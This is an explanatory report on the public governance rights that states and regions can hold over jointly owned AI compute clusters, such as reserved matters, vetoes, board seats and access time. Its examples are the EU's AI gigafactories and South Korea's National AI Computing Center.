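# Public governance rights over jointly owned AI compute infrastructure

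## What a public body can own and control in a compute cluster

A compute cluster is a large set of AI processors, linked by fast networks and run as one facility. Developers use clusters to train AI models, which can take weeks or months, and then to run the finished models for their users. Private companies build and operate most of the largest clusters. States, regions and cities increasingly contribute money, land, a grid connection or permission to build, and many want a say in later decisions, such as who rents the machines or who may buy the company that owns them.

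In early 2026 Canada's government invited companies to propose large AI data centres for Canadian users. The application form includes questions about corporate governance and prospective tenants, according to *Canada data centres* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. In October the British government published the Data Centre Covenant, a policy that promises to help some data centres get to the front of the queue for grid power. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), an article for investors, sets out the five tests they must meet in return. One concerns security, and includes secure computing for the National Health Service and information-sharing with government.

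Such bargains are hard to maintain because the public body usually delivers its part first. The developer needs the site and the power before it can build, while the operator performs its part over the following years. Once the processors are running, the public body has little left to withhold, so its influence depends on the rights it secured at the start.

### The layers of a cluster

A compute cluster has five layers, and each can have a different owner. The lowest layer is land and power. The second is the building, with its cooling and electrical equipment. The third is the processors and the network between them, the fourth is the software and staff that run the machines, and the fifth is the contracts under which customers obtain computing capacity.

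*The Rise of Strategic Joint Ventures and Alternative Structures* (2026), a guide by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, describes an increasingly common arrangement in which one company owns the property and leases it to another that operates the facility. As landlord, the property company can collect rent and enforce the lease, but it does not choose the customers or see what they compute.

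Processors are often financed separately from the building that houses them, partly because they age much faster. Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026) puts the average economic life of a GPU, the processor that most AI clusters use, at three to five years. The law firm also cites press reports of more than $11 billion in loans to specialist cloud companies for Nvidia chips. A building that a public body owns for twenty years may house four or more successive sets of processors, each financed by different lenders.

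The user of the processors may own none of this. TeckNexus' *Digital Infrastructure Insights for May 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, secured more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. Even an owner with a large majority of the shares may not operate the facility. The investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of Hyperion, a $27 billion AI campus in Louisiana, and Meta owns 20%. Bayarte and Bhargava's *Joint Ventures as the Operating System of AI Infrastructure* cites this as an example of a pattern in which the capital partner holds the majority while the operator runs delivery.

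Researchers disagree about which layer matters most for "sovereignty" over AI infrastructure. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites empirical studies in which the location of data overstated a country's control, because control depended on ownership, supply chains and the physical placement of machines. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) emphasizes operation: the ability to observe the system, make decisions, validate them and act. Owning the land lets a public body refuse to renew a lease in fifteen years, but only the people who run the scheduling software can stop a job immediately.

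### Votes and vetoes

Partners usually place the layers they share in a special purpose company, which is created to own and run a single project. They govern it as a joint venture, under an agreement that sets out who decides what. Ordinary decisions are made by simple majority, so a shareholder with 20% of the votes is outvoted whenever the others agree.

A larger minority stake can be a blocking minority, a shareholding just large enough to defeat a decision that needs more than a simple majority. English company law, for example, requires 75% of the votes cast to change a company's articles, its internal constitution, so anyone with slightly more than 25% can prevent a change. But a blocking minority can defeat only decisions that go to the shareholders, which normally don't include contracts with customers.

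Reserved matters fill that gap. These are decisions that the operator may take only with a named party's consent, and the consent right comes from the agreement, whatever the size of the party's holding. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner lists the annual budget, major contracts, new finance and the sale of the asset as the usual reserved matters in a data centre venture. Public bodies sometimes accept much less. Welsh Government's *Template Project Co Shareholders' Agreement* (2026), a standard contract for privately financed education buildings, limits the public side to a 20% stake and one director. Its reserved matters include guarantees of £100,000 or more, a damaging change to dividend policy, a stock-market listing and a move of the company's tax residence abroad. None covers customers or equipment. That omission matters little for a school, which has one customer, but a public body that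 copied the list for a cluster would have no consent right over the two decisions it is likely to care about most.

A public body that asks for stronger vetoes may have to record the project's borrowing in its own accounts, because statisticians look at who controls a project when they decide whose debt it is. The Welsh Government therefore rejects any amendment to the template that might affect the project's "off-balance sheet" classification.

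Foreign-investment and merger rules both depend on which vetoes amount to control. The American test for foreign investors, set out in *§ 800.208 Control* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), depends far more on the content of an investor's rights than on its percentage stake. An investor with 7% of the votes and the right to terminate a company's significant contracts controls the company, while an investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and a standard set of minority protections does not. Those protections include a veto on the sale of substantially all the company's assets and a right to buy new shares to avoid dilution. Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction for competition law. A veto over the business plan, the budget or the choice of senior managers gives joint control, while a veto over liquidation or changes to the company's statutes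 only protects an investment. A public body that wants to steer a cluster needs controlling rights, which are the ones an operator will resist.

A veto is the power to stop a decision, either by refusing prior consent or by objecting afterwards. The difference matters for a public body with few staff, because if it doesn't respond, a decision that needs its prior consent is blocked, while one it must object to by a deadline goes ahead. Sometimes a separate approval body outside the company holds the power of consent, as in the European Union's AI gigafactories.

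Governments can also attach their vetoes to a golden share, which gives its holder special powers out of proportion to the capital it represents. For example, Brazil's government holds about 5% of the aircraft maker Embraer and can veto a takeover (Bauerle Danzman 2025, *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*). Unlike a reserved matter in a contract, a golden share is part of the company's constitution, so it remains when the other shareholders change. Like any veto, it lets a government stop a company from cutting its spending but gives the government few means of making a company in difficulty spend the money, a weakness Bauerle Danzman raises about promised investment at US Steel.

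### When the partners cannot agree

Ordinary joint ventures have clauses to resolve the deadlock that results when a partner refuses consent. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner describes options ranging from mediation and decision by an expert to clauses that force one partner to buy or sell. In a typical "Russian roulette" clause, one partner names a price, and the other must either sell its shares at that price or buy the first partner's. In a common form of the "Texas shoot-out", both partners submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder buys the other's shares.

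Such clauses favour whoever can raise money quickly. A public body with 20% would have to find the money to buy the other 80% at short notice, or lose both its stake and its veto. Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, avoided this problem in its standard terms for public minority stakes in privately financed projects. Its *Government response* (2013) to a consultation on those terms states that an issue needing approval as a reserved matter does not count as a dispute, so the other shareholders cannot take a refusal through the dispute procedure, and the existing arrangements continue. This is probably the most valuable provision in a shareholders' agreement for a public body, and it burdens the operator most in a business where speed matters. Bayarte and Bhargava warn that long lists of reserved matters can stall AI ventures, and that deadlocks usually arise over customer mix, the allocation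 of capacity and the pace of investment.

### Directors and observers

An oversight seat is a place on the governing body for a public appointee, who is either a director with a vote or an observer without one. Under the HM Treasury terms, a shareholder may appoint one director for each 15% it holds. A single public director can argue, ask for papers and vote, but will rarely decide anything alone. Quorum rules help only a little, because although the Welsh template requires the public director's presence for a valid meeting, the company can adjourn if that director stays away and then meet without one.

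Legal duties further limit what a public director can do. The law firm CMS's *Advising the Board on Joint Venture Governance Risk* explains that directors owe their duties to the joint venture company, not to the shareholder that appointed them. A public director who voted against a profitable and lawful customer only because a minister disliked the customer would be in a difficult position. The British government publishes *Guidance for directors of companies fully or partly owned by the public sector* to help appointees with such conflicts. Under the Treasury's terms, the public director must also step aside when the company and the public authority go to court against each other.

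Observers cannot block decisions, and their access is less secure than a director's. A simple majority of directors can exclude the observer from a discussion if they decide this is reasonable, although under the HM Treasury terms the observer stays in place even after the government has sold its shares. A contract published by Tideway, the company behind London's new main sewer tunnel, gives the observer better protection. If extra public capital is requested for the project, the minister may send an observer, who receives all board papers after signing a confidentiality undertaking. The minister can later appoint directors instead.

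### Rights over the machines

Board papers show how a company is doing financially but may not show how its processors are being used. An information right obliges the company to send specified facts, while an audit right allows the holder to inspect the records and check them. The Welsh template gives shareholders audited accounts, regular cash-flow statements and notice of a default within seven days, which is reasonable for an investor. Someone overseeing a cluster would also need records of which customer used how many processors, for how long and, as far as customer confidentiality permits, for what purpose.

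Access time is a share of a cluster's computing capacity reserved for a named party. It gives a university or health service machines to work on but no authority over the rest of the cluster. An off-take contract also secures capacity, but it commits the buyer in advance to pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it. If the purchase is large and early enough for the facility to secure financing, the buyer is an anchor customer and can ask for other rights in exchange. It has the most bargaining power before the lenders commit their money.

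A usage condition is a rule on who may use a cluster or for what purpose. Of all these rights, it addresses people's worries about AI most directly, because it can exclude a type of customer or work. It depends on an information or audit right, since a public body cannot enforce a rule if it doesn't learn of breaches.

A step-in right lets its holder take over operation of the cluster when the operator fails. Bayarte and Bhargava recommend one that applies when the partner responsible for electricity misses its milestones. Because only failure triggers the right, a public body can't use it against an operator that runs the cluster efficiently for a purpose the public body opposes. The holder also needs engineers, software licences and the cooperation of lenders, and should arrange these beforehand.

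### Where the rights come from

The same right can have different legal bases. A ban on certain customers, for example, might appear in a shareholders' agreement, a lease or an act of parliament, and how durable it is depends on who can alter the document.

| Source | Rights it commonly carries | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Votes, board seats, golden shares | The shareholders, by the majority that company law and the articles require |
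| Contract | Reserved matters, access time, step-in rights | The parties, by agreement |
| Statute | Power to block a sale or restrict a use | The legislature |
| Lease | Usage conditions tied to the site, return of the land | Landlord and tenant, by agreement |
| Licence | Permission to build or operate, with conditions | The issuing authority, within its legal powers |

Shares are the most familiar source of control, but not always the best one. Under the Tideway contract, reserved matters need the minister's prior written approval, even though private investors own the shares and the minister is not a party to their shareholders' agreement. Control through shares can also be suspended. Under the Welsh template, a shareholder in material breach loses its directors' votes until it remedies the breach. If the parties dispute this, the other main shareholders' reasonable written view prevails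 until the dispute is resolved.

A state can have statutory powers over companies in which it owns no stake. Morgan Lewis' *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026), another law firm's briefing, notes that British ministers have broad powers under the National Security and Investment Act to block acquisitions or attach conditions to them. Statute can also override contracts. Under the Data Centre Covenant, the British government may use planning legislation to move existing grid connection contracts to strategic projects. The government's consultation response, published the same day, says only that it is considering this, and Legal 500 point out that neither document explains whether the contract holder must consent or will receive compensation. A city that relies on a contract risks a national parliament changing the law that applies to it.

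The table deliberately omits policy. Because the Covenant's tests are policy, ministers can revise them alone, and the tests do not bind an operator until they become part of a contract, a licence or a planning decision. A draft planning statement would make several of them assessment criteria for larger projects in England.

### An invented example

Suppose a regional government holds 20% of a special purpose company that owns a cluster of 10,000 processors. The operator holds the other 80% and runs the machines. The region has one reserved matter, the sale of the company, and 20% of access time. Shareholders appoint one director for each full 15% they hold, so the operator appoints five directors and the region appoints one.

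The operator first wants to rent half of the cluster to a new foreign customer. The region cannot stop this. Management may treat the contract as routine business, and if it reaches the board, the region loses the vote five to one. The region's access time protects only its own fifth of the capacity. A national export control might forbid the deal, but the region neither writes nor enforces such controls.

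Two years later the operator plans an upgrade that adds 10,000 processors, each three times as fast as the old ones. The region cannot stop this either, and its share of the larger cluster depends on the contract's wording. Measured in old processors, the cluster grows from 10,000 to 40,000. If the contract grants the region 20% of total capacity, its share grows to 8,000. If the contract grants 2,000 named processors, the region keeps those, and its share falls to 5% of the total.

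The way new chips are financed can also weaken a region's position. If the company issues 60 new shares for every 100 existing ones, a region that buys none drops from 20% to 12.5%. A right to buy its proportion of new shares protects the region only if it has the cash, and the Welsh template allows fifteen business days to accept the first offer, much less time than most public bodies need to approve the money. The operator might instead lease the new chips from a separate finance company, and then the special purpose company never owns them.

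The operator then finds a buyer for the whole company. The region can veto the sale, but it should check that its veto overrides any drag-along right, which lets a majority shareholder compel the minority to sell on the same terms, and any clause that lets either partner force a sale after a fixed period, often seven to ten years. Unless the veto is drafted to cover these cases, the operator could also sell its own parent company, sell the processors separately or sign away most of the capacity for a decade. The company could also get a new owner if lenders seize the shares after a default. Under the Tideway contract, the minister may terminate the agreement if lenders enforce their security and an unsuitable owner results.

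Finally, a customer begins to train a model that the region's advisers consider dangerous, perhaps because it could help people make biological weapons. The region cannot stop the run and may not hear of it, since company accounts do not record what customers compute. Its director can call a board meeting, at ten business days' notice under the Welsh template, but would be outvoted again. The region's access time does slow the run. A run that would take 80 days on the whole cluster takes about 100 on four-fifths of it, if speed rises in proportion to the number of processors. The customer can copy the finished model's files elsewhere, so damages paid a year later would not undo the harm. To stop the run, the region would have needed a usage condition that covered it, records that revealed it early, and a person with both the authority and the technical access to halt it.

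## The European Union's AI gigafactories

The region in that example had only the rights it had negotiated as a shareholder. The European Union's planned "AI gigafactories" are very large compute clusters that private consortia will build and run with some public money. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) requires each gigafactory to have a public governance body, and the operator needs that body's approval for three kinds of decision. Unlike the region's rights, these approval rights do not depend on holding shares, and they apply even if the public side owns none of the machines.

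No gigafactory exists yet. In July 2026, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) opened the competition to build up to seven. EuroHPC JU is the EU body in charge of the gigafactories, and through it the European Commission and 38 participating states buy supercomputers and share them among researchers and companies. According to its *Tender Specifications* (2026), its most powerful AI system, JUPITER in Germany, has a capacity equal to about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. A full-size gigafactory must have a capacity equal to at least 75,000.

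### What the public money buys

Article 12b of the regulation caps the EU's contribution at 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure. The participating states that support the gigafactory must at least match the EU's contribution, so if each side pays 17%, public money covers about a third of that cost. The consortium pays the rest, as well as the running costs and, under the tender, the cost of the building.

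The regulation allows the EU to contribute through either co-ownership or an off-take contract. Under co-ownership, EuroHPC JU pays up to 17% of the capital cost and owns a corresponding part of the equipment for at least five years. If it then transfers its part to the consortium, the EU receives access time equivalent to the remaining value. Under an off-take contract, EuroHPC JU promises to buy access time for at least five years, up to the same share of the capital cost. In both cases, a substantial upgrade of the cluster extends the period.

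Access time is proportional to financial contribution, so a state that contributes half as much as the EU receives half as much access time. EuroHPC JU's Governing Board decides how to use the EU's share, within limits. Users must be based in a member state or an associated country, and access is free for public bodies and for the private innovation work of small and growing companies. The Board can also set special rules for strategic or security projects.

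The approval rights, by contrast, do not depend on the size of the contribution, so they cannot be diluted as a minority shareholder's votes can. If a consortium builds a cluster three times as large as the tender requires, the public share of the capacity falls, but the same three kinds of decision still need approval.

### The three decisions that need approval

Under paragraph 18 of Article 12b, the consortium needs the public governance body's explicit prior approval for:

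- any proposed agreement to give an entity from a third country (one outside the EU) access to the cluster, if the agreement "might raise concerns regarding the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security";
- substantial changes to the gigafactory's legal and financial structure, or to its control, that affect the interests of the EU or the participating states, such as a new ultimate owner, the relocation of critical assets outside the EU or a major financial restructuring;
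- a "significant change in the strategic purpose of the AI gigafactory".

These are reserved matters that need explicit approval, so a decision cannot go ahead if no reply comes. Article 12b sets no deadline for a reply, and the consortium could face delays unless its contract sets one.

Article 12b does not specify who judges whether an agreement with a foreign customer might raise concerns. Under the tender, the consortium screens requests for access, so in practice it will probably decide which requests the governance body sees. The body will regularly monitor the cluster's types of users and how the screening works, but if it finds weaknesses, it may only suggest additional measures.

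It is also unclear when an entity is "from" a third country. Large American cloud companies often sign European contracts through subsidiaries in Ireland or Luxembourg. Such a contract would need approval if the test is ultimate control, but not if it is place of incorporation. Elsewhere the regulation expressly refers to entities under the direct or indirect control of people or companies in a third country, so the absence of that wording from this provision could matter in a dispute.

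The list is broad compared with the invented region's single reserved matter. It covers a plan to ship the processors abroad and the sale of the operator or its parent company, because the regulation refers to ultimate ownership. A new generation of chips needs approval only if its financing amounts to a major restructuring. A dangerous training run by a European customer needs no approval, since it involves no foreign entity, no new owner and probably no change of strategic purpose. The tender requires gigafactories to comply with the EU's AI Act, but other authorities enforce that law.

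### Votes on the Governing Board

The public governance body of a gigafactory is separate from EuroHPC JU's Governing Board, which oversees all of the organisation's work. The Board takes decisions "related to" each gigafactory's public governance body, a phrase that probably covers the body's set-up and rules. For these decisions, Article 6(5b) of EuroHPC JU's Statutes divides the states' votes in proportion to the money each has committed to that gigafactory. A decision needs at least 75% of all votes, including those of absent members.

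Paragraph 6(5a) gives the states "the remaining 50%" of the votes on other gigafactory matters, which implies that the EU holds half. If the same split applies under 6(5b), and two states contribute €120 million and €80 million, the amounts in an example in the tender, the larger contributor would have 60% of the states' half. This amounts to 30% of all votes, and the smaller contributor would have 20% of all votes.

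| Who votes against | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The state paying €120 million | 50% + 20% = 70% | Fails |
| The state paying €80 million | 50% + 30% = 80% | Passes |
| The EU | 30% + 20% = 50% | Fails |

Only the larger contributor therefore has a blocking minority. A state can block a decision alone only if it provides more than half of the states' money. If two states pay €100 million each, each has 25% of the votes and neither can block alone, because the EU and the other state together have exactly the 75% required. A sole national contributor has 50%, so it and the EU must agree on everything. Missing a vote has the same effect as voting against.

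Votes on other decisions about gigafactories, such as the selection of consortia and the conditions for the EU's access time, are not weighted by financial contribution. These decisions need the EU's vote and those of at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of those states' population.

None of these percentages applies to votes inside the public governance body. Preliminary slides from June, EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), give one representative each to the Commission and every national contracting authority. The state that pays €80 million would therefore have as many seats as the state that pays €120 million. The regulation leaves the body's working arrangements to the contract for each gigafactory, and the slides give no voting rule. With a simple majority, the two states could approve a foreign customer that the Commission opposed.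 If the body needed unanimity, the smaller contributor could block that customer, although it cannot block anything alone on the Governing Board.

### The July 2026 tender

EuroHPC JU divided the seven planned sites into two lots, and each site will grow in two phases. The table lists the minimum number of processors, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| | Lot 1: medium-scale | Lot 2: large-scale |
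|---|---|---|
| Sites | 4 | 3 |
| Processors in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU money per site in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Processors in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU money per site in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Of the EU's €5 billion contribution, only the €1 billion for phase 1 is firm, with €400 million for the medium-scale sites and €600 million for the large ones. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which was still under negotiation when the tender opened. Matching payments from member states would bring the public total to €10 billion. Eighteen member states have signed the joint procurement agreement, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

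The 17% cap applies in both phases, so a site may receive less than the amount in the table. A large site would need computing equipment worth almost €5.9 billion to qualify for the EU's full €1 billion over both phases, but EuroHPC JU estimates the investment for an entire gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more. Unless the large sites cost well above that estimate, some of the EU's full contribution will remain unspent.

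Bidders must present a binding roadmap to full size, although the EU does not guarantee the phase 2 money. If they receive it, they have up to twelve months to complete the expansion, and the price per unit of computing performance may not exceed the one in their original bid.

The public authorities will buy access to AI development platforms and finished AI services, not just processor time. At medium-scale sites, half of their initial access time is for platforms on which researchers and developers can train and adapt models. The other half is for finished services, such as ready-to-use models, which suit public administrations and small companies without AI specialists. At large sites, 60% is for platforms and 40% is for finished services.

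The share of a cluster's capacity that the EU and the states receive will depend on the prices in the winning bid. A large site that opens with the minimum 40,000 processors can supply about 1.75 billion processor-hours over five years. At a hypothetical average price of €2 an hour, the €400 million from the EU and the states would buy 200 million hours, or about 11% of the capacity. At €4, it would buy less than 6%.

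Public users also cannot insist on having the whole machine at once. For exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large model, the consortium need only make its best efforts to provide one undivided block of processors, at a mutually agreed time. A government that wanted to train its own frontier model in an emergency might have to wait for a commercial customer to finish.

### From co-owner to customer

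EuroHPC JU originally intended to let bidders choose between the two forms of public support. According to questions and answers it published before the call, a consortium could request either capital funding up front or an off-take contract paid over about five years. The off-take payments would total more, to reflect the consortium's cost of capital. The July tender offers only off-take.

With this change, the public side loses some security. If the operator becomes insolvent, an owner can usually recover its machines, while a customer often has only a claim for money alongside other creditors. After five years, a co-owner would also have equipment of some value, or extra access time in exchange for it, while a customer's rights would expire. But co-ownership would not have given the EU control over the whole cluster, because an owner of 17% of the processors can refuse to sell them but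 has no say, as owner, over the other 83%.

Off-take also improves the public side's position because payments start only when the cluster has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate. The slides describe quarterly claims for services that the consortium has already delivered. At a large site in phase 1, the EU and the states would pay about €20 million a quarter for five years. They could withhold payment for services they did not receive, although the sums are small for a project that costs billions. Meanwhile, the consortium must finance the construction on the promise of later payment, and it bears the risk that the processors, which age quickly, lose their value sooner than expected.

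The EU's state aid rules restrict government support for particular companies. In the same answers, EuroHPC JU told member states that they would have no role in evaluating or selecting bids, partly so that the support would not legally count as an individual state's decision. A government that promised money only to a gigafactory within a single country would gain some control over which consortia it financed, which would put that legal position in doubt. The tender adds that if states want to spend more than the EU to obtain extra access time, the excess must comply with state aid rules. Governments therefore have to stay out of the selection, and gain approval rights over what the company does only after EuroHPC JU has chosen it.

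### The legal basis for a customer's veto

The EU can veto a gigafactory's other customers even when it is only a customer itself under an off-take contract, a power customers rarely have. It keeps this veto because the regulation links the public governance body to public funding rather than ownership. The body's members represent the Commission and the states that fund the gigafactory, and Article 12b treats a guaranteed purchase of access time as one form of EU contribution. As an EU regulation, the regulation applies directly, without national legislation.

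The tender also cites Article 136(3) of the Financial Regulation, the rules for spending the EU budget, as a basis for measures to protect security and public order. This gives a buyer of computing services a reason to impose conditions on the whole facility, including the parts it does not use. For access by foreign entities, the tender also cites Article I.18 of the model framework contract. Bidders accept the model contract's terms when they bid, so the winner cannot negotiate them after EuroHPC JU has committed itself.

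Security is a stronger justification for keeping out a company controlled by a hostile government than for stopping one European investor from selling to another because ministers prefer the present owner. European courts have often ruled against golden shares that gave national governments such discretion. The regulation's wording is broader, since it protects the "interests" of the EU and the states, but a consortium could challenge a refusal unrelated to security.

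EuroHPC JU's June slides summarise further safeguards in the framework contract. The consortium may use the processors only for the gigafactory and may not transfer them without the agreement of EuroHPC JU and the national authorities. The governance body monitors the project's finances and can request information about planned changes in ownership or organisation. The EU's courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. If a consortium ignored the body's refusal, the public side would have to rely on remedies such as damages or termination, since it would have no machines of its own to withdraw.

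It is less certain how long these rights last. The framework contract runs for 78 months, which allows up to 18 months of preparation and five years of operation. Individual purchase contracts under it can continue for up to 24 months longer. The states' special votes on the Governing Board end when the guaranteed purchase expires. Article 12b sets no end date for the public governance body, but the contract containing most of the detail about its powers will probably expire long before the building wears out. A consortium that wanted a controversial buyer or customer might therefore be able to wait until the public rights expire.

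The United States may also influence how these machines are used. According to the slides, consortia that buy American processors must take measures to comply with any US restrictions on the use of those chips. The tender requires the core infrastructure to be immune from interference through non-EU laws. A consortium could meet both requirements if the US only restricted who may use the chips, but they would conflict if US officials asked for records about users that EU rules forbade the consortium to hand over.

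### Foreign investors and cloud companies

Each bidder must appoint a coordinator, a company that leads the project and represents it to EuroHPC JU. EU companies or citizens must control the coordinator. The tender defines control as the capacity to exercise decisive influence, including through board composition, financial and commercial links, and special voting rights such as golden shares and "veto rights of any kind". A foreign fund with a small stake and a strong veto could therefore disqualify a coordinator. Unlike the American test for foreign investors, the definition has no exemption for standard minority protections.

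The EU's own approval rights also look like control, because a foreign investor who could veto a change of owner and a change of purpose would risk failing the tender's test. The regulation nevertheless presents the public approvals as compatible with the consortium's "management and operational autonomy". They are compatible if the public body rarely uses its powers, but less so if it regularly refuses customers.

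The control test is much looser for the other consortium members, which may come from any OECD country and some others. Orru reported in *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026* that OpenAI had expressed interest in joining consortia. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said at the time that non-EU companies could take part if Europeans owned the majority of the consortium and no "high-risk" suppliers were involved.

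A large cloud company could gain more influence as a customer than as a member. The gigafactories need buyers for the capacity that public authorities do not take, and the tender explicitly allows global cloud companies to become anchor customers. They may operate their part of the cluster themselves. The services they sell to their users may fall outside the sovereignty conditions, including the rule that data must stay in the EU. But the duty to supervise and screen end users covers the whole facility "without exception", including capacity that a cloud company manages or resells.

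Suppose an American cloud company rents 70% of a gigafactory's computing capacity and resells it to thousands of customers. If this contract counts as a third-country agreement that might raise concerns, the governance body's best opportunity to set conditions is before the parties sign. It could withhold approval until the contract requires the cloud company to identify its end users and report on them. Without such a clause, the consortium would have a duty to screen users whom only the cloud company knows. Even good screening mainly establishes who the users are, so an approved user could still train a dangerous model.

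A customer of that size may also be able to dictate upgrades and prices without owning any shares. The tender's definition includes "commercial links conferring control", so the contract might count as a change of control and need approval for that reason too. But the definition was written for the procurement, and paragraph 18 of Article 12b does not say whether it applies there.

EuroHPC JU expects this dependence to decline. It wants cloud companies to help make the gigafactories viable at the start, and asks bidders for a timetable for bringing in more of Europe's AI companies and researchers as customers. Bidders must also plan for a European-controlled software stack within four years of opening. EuroHPC JU will judge these plans when it compares the bids, before anyone can know whether the European customers will come.

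### The case for an industry-led model, and its critics

The main argument for leaving the gigafactories to industry is their cost. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a November note, put the cost at €3–5 billion per site and concluded that this required a more market-driven approach than earlier public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the press release for the tender, describes public money as an anchor customer that lowers investors' risk and helps attract more than €20 billion of private capital. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reported that Virkkunen called access to computing power on this scale a "strategic necessity" for Europe.

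The Commission can also argue that it gets a lot of influence for its money. Seven sites at €4–5 billion each would cost €28–35 billion. The firm public commitment, €1 billion from the EU and at least as much from the states, is around 6–7% of that. A private investor with 7% of a company could not usually veto a new owner.

Critics point out that little of the money is certain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) contrasts the headline figure of €30 billion with the EU's firm €1 billion and notes that industry will pay for most of the programme. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* compares the same €30 billion with the more than $600 billion that large American technology companies plan to spend on data centres this year. These criticisms also matter for governance. A consortium that earns most of its income from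 commercial customers has a strong reason to satisfy them first, and an operator that can easily raise private capital could decide that the public money is not worth the conditions.

Some industry bodies want stricter conditions. In a March letter, the European AI Forum (EAIF, 2026) supports the gigafactories but argues that they will serve European independence only if procurement includes robust safeguards from the outset. It points to the regulation's power to restrict or exclude non-EU members of consortia. ADR Association's *Open standards for Europe's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an open letter from the same month, asks the Commission to require open standards in the hosting agreements so that European technology can replace foreign components as it matures. It also warns that a cluster getting most of its critical parts from one foreign supplier remains vulnerable whatever software it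 runs.

The Commission can do little to meet the last demand. Virkkunen acknowledged in December 2025 that the EU could not yet develop and make such chips itself, according to Orru, and the Commission has since signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The public governance body also has little power over this dependence, because it can stop a consortium from moving critical equipment out of Europe but cannot make a supplier deliver the next generation of chips.

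### Delays and bidders

ITPro reported that an informal call for interest drew 77 proposals. EuroHPC JU set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for firm bids, then moved it to 3 December. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported on 22 October that no bids had come in. The lack of bids at that point is weak evidence about demand, because companies tend to submit large bids shortly before the deadline.

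On 5 November EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) announced a further extension of the deadline for medium-scale sites, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could complete their budget procedures and commit their money. At the end of the month El Derecho reported that the deadline for large sites had moved to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare. Neither explanation mentions the approval rights. These rights may still worry investors, but the known delays have more to do with public budgets and bid preparation.

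Some bidders have lost patience with the delays. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the gigafactory project at the Czech company České Radiokomunikace, said that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional and that Europe needed investment rather than more paperwork, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. The company is already building a large data centre near Prague that it could expand into a gigafactory. Although the EU has not signed anything yet, the company has agreements with a Spanish and a German company that together want to take tens of megawatts of capacity.

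The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027. The winners will have up to 18 months after signing to begin operations, so the first clusters might not open until the second half of 2028.

The consortium bidding for a large site in Spain includes the Spanish government, the government of Catalonia, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho. If the bid wins, the Spanish state will belong to the consortium that asks for approval, buy access time from it, and have a seat on the body that grants approval. The regulation requires special conflict-of-interest safeguards when a technology supplier joins a consortium, but Article 12b contains no equivalent safeguards for when a government joins.

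## South Korea's National AI Computing Center

The EU wrote its approval rights into law before it sought bidders. South Korea first tried to control its national cluster by owning most of the company that would build it, but no private company bid. The government then dropped its plan for a majority stake, found a single bidder, and now holds 29% of the shares.

### The plan for a public majority

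South Korea had few of the processors that AI developers need. It had 1,961 Nvidia H100s in 2023, according to the national AI committee's February 2025 plan, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (국가인공지능위원회, 2025). One Korean company took 120 days to train a model on 512 H100s, while a foreign competitor used about 16,000 to train a model more than twelve times as large in 54 days.

The committee proposed a National AI Computing Center outside the Seoul region, to serve companies, universities and research institutes. A special purpose company would build and run it, with the public sector holding 51% of the shares and private investors 49%. Each side would contribute up to ₩200 billion over six years, according to the news site 비즈한국's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid*, and the company would borrow the rest of a budget of up to ₩2.5 trillion (about $1.8 billion). By 2030, half of the centre's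 AI chips were to be Korean. The committee expected the company to be set up by the third quarter of 2025 and to start work on the centre in the fourth.

The tender documents said the private partners would lead management. But with 51% of the votes, the public side could win any ordinary shareholder vote alone, including the election of directors, so the private partners would have managed the company only as long as the public side allowed it.

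### The buy-back condition

The tender also gave the public side a put option, which is a right to sell something to a named party on terms agreed in advance. Here the private partners would have to buy the public side's shares and pay interest on top. With invented figures for the interest and the timing, it could have worked like this:

1. The public side pays ₩200 billion for its shares, and the private partners pay about the same for theirs.
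2. The company borrows the rest of the money, builds the centre and fills it with processors that lose most of their value within a few years.
3. Revenue falls short and the company closes. Its lenders take everything that remains, so the shares are worthless.
4. The public side uses its option. At 4% interest a year for five years, the private partners owe it ₩243 billion.

The partners have lost ₩443 billion on an investment of ₩200 billion, while the public side has lost nothing. If the centre had succeeded, the public side could have kept its shares and taken 51% of the profits.

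Press accounts differ on what would have triggered the option. The Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications* describes a duty to buy when the company is liquidated, as in the example. 비즈한국 describes a duty to buy whenever the government demands it. That would have been harsher, because the partners might have had to raise the money while still paying for construction, and the government could have used the threat of a sale to win arguments about how to run the centre.

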